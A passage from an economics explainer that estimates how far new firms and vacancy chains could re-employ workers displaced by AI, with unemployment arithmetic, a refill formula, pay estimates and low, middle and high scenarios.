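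Unemployment would also rise much further. Briggs expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point at its peak, provided that the losses are spread over ten years and most people find work within a year. A simple check supports him. The number of extra unemployed people at any time is roughly the number displaced per year multiplied by the average time they spend looking for work, in years. In a workforce of 170 million, that gives:

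| Average time without work | 15 million displaced over ten years | 15 million displaced over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.75 million (0.4%) | 2.5 million (1.5%) |
| One year | 1.5 million (0.9%) | 5 million (2.9%) |

Average searches would probably be longer in the three-year case, since more people would be competing for each job.

A recession could compress the losses in this way. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years and fell sharply in recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027 and expects AI displacement to have a larger impact only after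 that year.

Startups also create fewer jobs in a recession. They created 2.0 million jobs in the year to March 2006, but 1.4 million in the year to March 2010.

### Vacancy chains

Displaced workers can benefit from startups without working at one. Suppose a startup creates a job and hires a customer service manager from a hospital to fill it. The hospital replaces her with an office manager from a dental practice, and the dental practice hires Ana, a displaced worker. The startup's one new job has led to Ana's reemployment at a firm that may be 30 years old. Economists call this series of moves a vacancy chain.

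If every employer refills its vacancy, the chain continues until it reaches someone without a job. Each new job then takes one person out of unemployment or brings one into the workforce, no matter whom the startup hires. But the hospital might not replace its customer service manager if it decides that AI can do most of her work. The chain would then stop with one job added at the startup and one lost at the hospital, and Ana would not get a job.

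The average number of jobless people who find work for each new job is:

h = (1 − e) + e × r × h, so h = (1 − e) / (1 − er)

- e is the share of hires who already have a job.
- r is the share of vacated jobs that employers refill.
- h appears on both sides because each refilled vacancy works like a new job, with the same chance of going to someone without work.

If half of all hires already have a job, h is 1 when employers refill every vacancy, 0.8 when they refill three in four, and 0.67 when they refill half. If they refilled none, h would be 0.5, the share of new jobs that go directly to jobless people.

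In jobs that AI can largely do, a reasonable guess is that employers replace three in four workers who leave. 赵 reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* that employment fell by an average of about 25% over five years in the 25 occupations Briggs studied. If a fifth of the workers in such an occupation leave each year, about 100 people leave per 100 jobs over five years, so a loss of 25 jobs means that employers replaced roughly 75 of them. Many vacancy chains also pass through jobs that AI barely affects, such as nursing, where employers would replace a larger share of the workers who leave.

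Some evidence supports the first link in these chains. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, found that business applications and resignations rose together. In Decker's later county data, a 10% larger rise in applications was associated with about a 1.6% larger rise in worker churn, while the association with job destruction was only a quarter as strong. Decker thinks many people were resigning to join or start new firms. That's plausible, but a booming local economy could also have increased both applications and resignations. The data also don't show who filled the vacated jobs, and a chain may end with the hiring of a new graduate instead of a displaced worker.

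New firms start only a small share of these chains. Americans quit 3.2 million jobs in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, more than the lasting jobs new firms add in a year. If employers left even a modest share of the jobs people quit unfilled, the lost openings could easily outnumber any that additional startups create.

### What the new jobs would pay

The calculation for Ben combined the loss from the layoff, L, with the pay gap between new and older firms, g:

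Pay = (1 − L)(1 − g) × pay without the layoff

Take people who would have earned $80,000 without the layoff. The estimates from earlier sections give three possible averages:

- **$69,500, or 87%.** The layoff costs them 10%, about the long-run loss for men laid off in good years, and the new firm pays 3.5% less than the average older one.
- **$61,800, or 77%.** They have the same losses as Ben in the average startup job, 16% from the layoff and 8% from joining a startup.
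- **$50,400, or 63%.** The layoff costs them 25%, as in Pennsylvania, and they join very small startups that pay 16% less.

Workers who find jobs at large, established firms through a vacancy chain would avoid the startup gap, so in the second case they would earn about $67,200. However, the job they get may pay less than the one the startup created, because people usually leave a job for a better one.

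These averages cover only people who find work. Briggs expects lower-wage workers to have the fewest alternatives and expects income inequality to widen, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*.

### Low, middle and high cases

The low case uses the bottom of Goldman's 2025 range. The middle case uses Briggs's current forecast. In the high case, AI displaces all 15 million workers over three years, during a slump that cuts new firms' job creation by 30%, about as much as it fell between 2006 and 2010.

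| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced by AI | 5 million over ten years | 15 million over ten years | 15 million over three years |
| Displaced per year | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| Lasting jobs new firms add per year | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.4 million |
| Vacated jobs that employers refill | All | Three in four | Half |
| Jobless people hired per new job | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
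| Required rise in new firms' lasting jobs | 25% | 94% | 536% |
| Displaced workers absorbed if those jobs rise by 12% | 48% | 13% | 2% |
| Average pay at new firms, relative to pay without the layoff | 87% | 77% | 63% |

The 12% in the second-to-last row is how much startup jobs rose after the pandemic. In the middle case, a rise that large would provide work for about 190,000 additional people a year, or 1.9 million over the decade. All three cases assume that displaced workers fill every additional opening, so the true numbers would be lower if graduates and other job seekers took some of those jobs.

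The required rise depends most on the speed of displacement. In the middle case, where the losses take ten years, it is 94%. Changing one assumption at a time raises it to 313% if the losses take three years, 146% if the number of displaced workers increases to 14% of the workforce, 134% if startup hiring slumps, and 113% if employers refill only half of vacated jobs.
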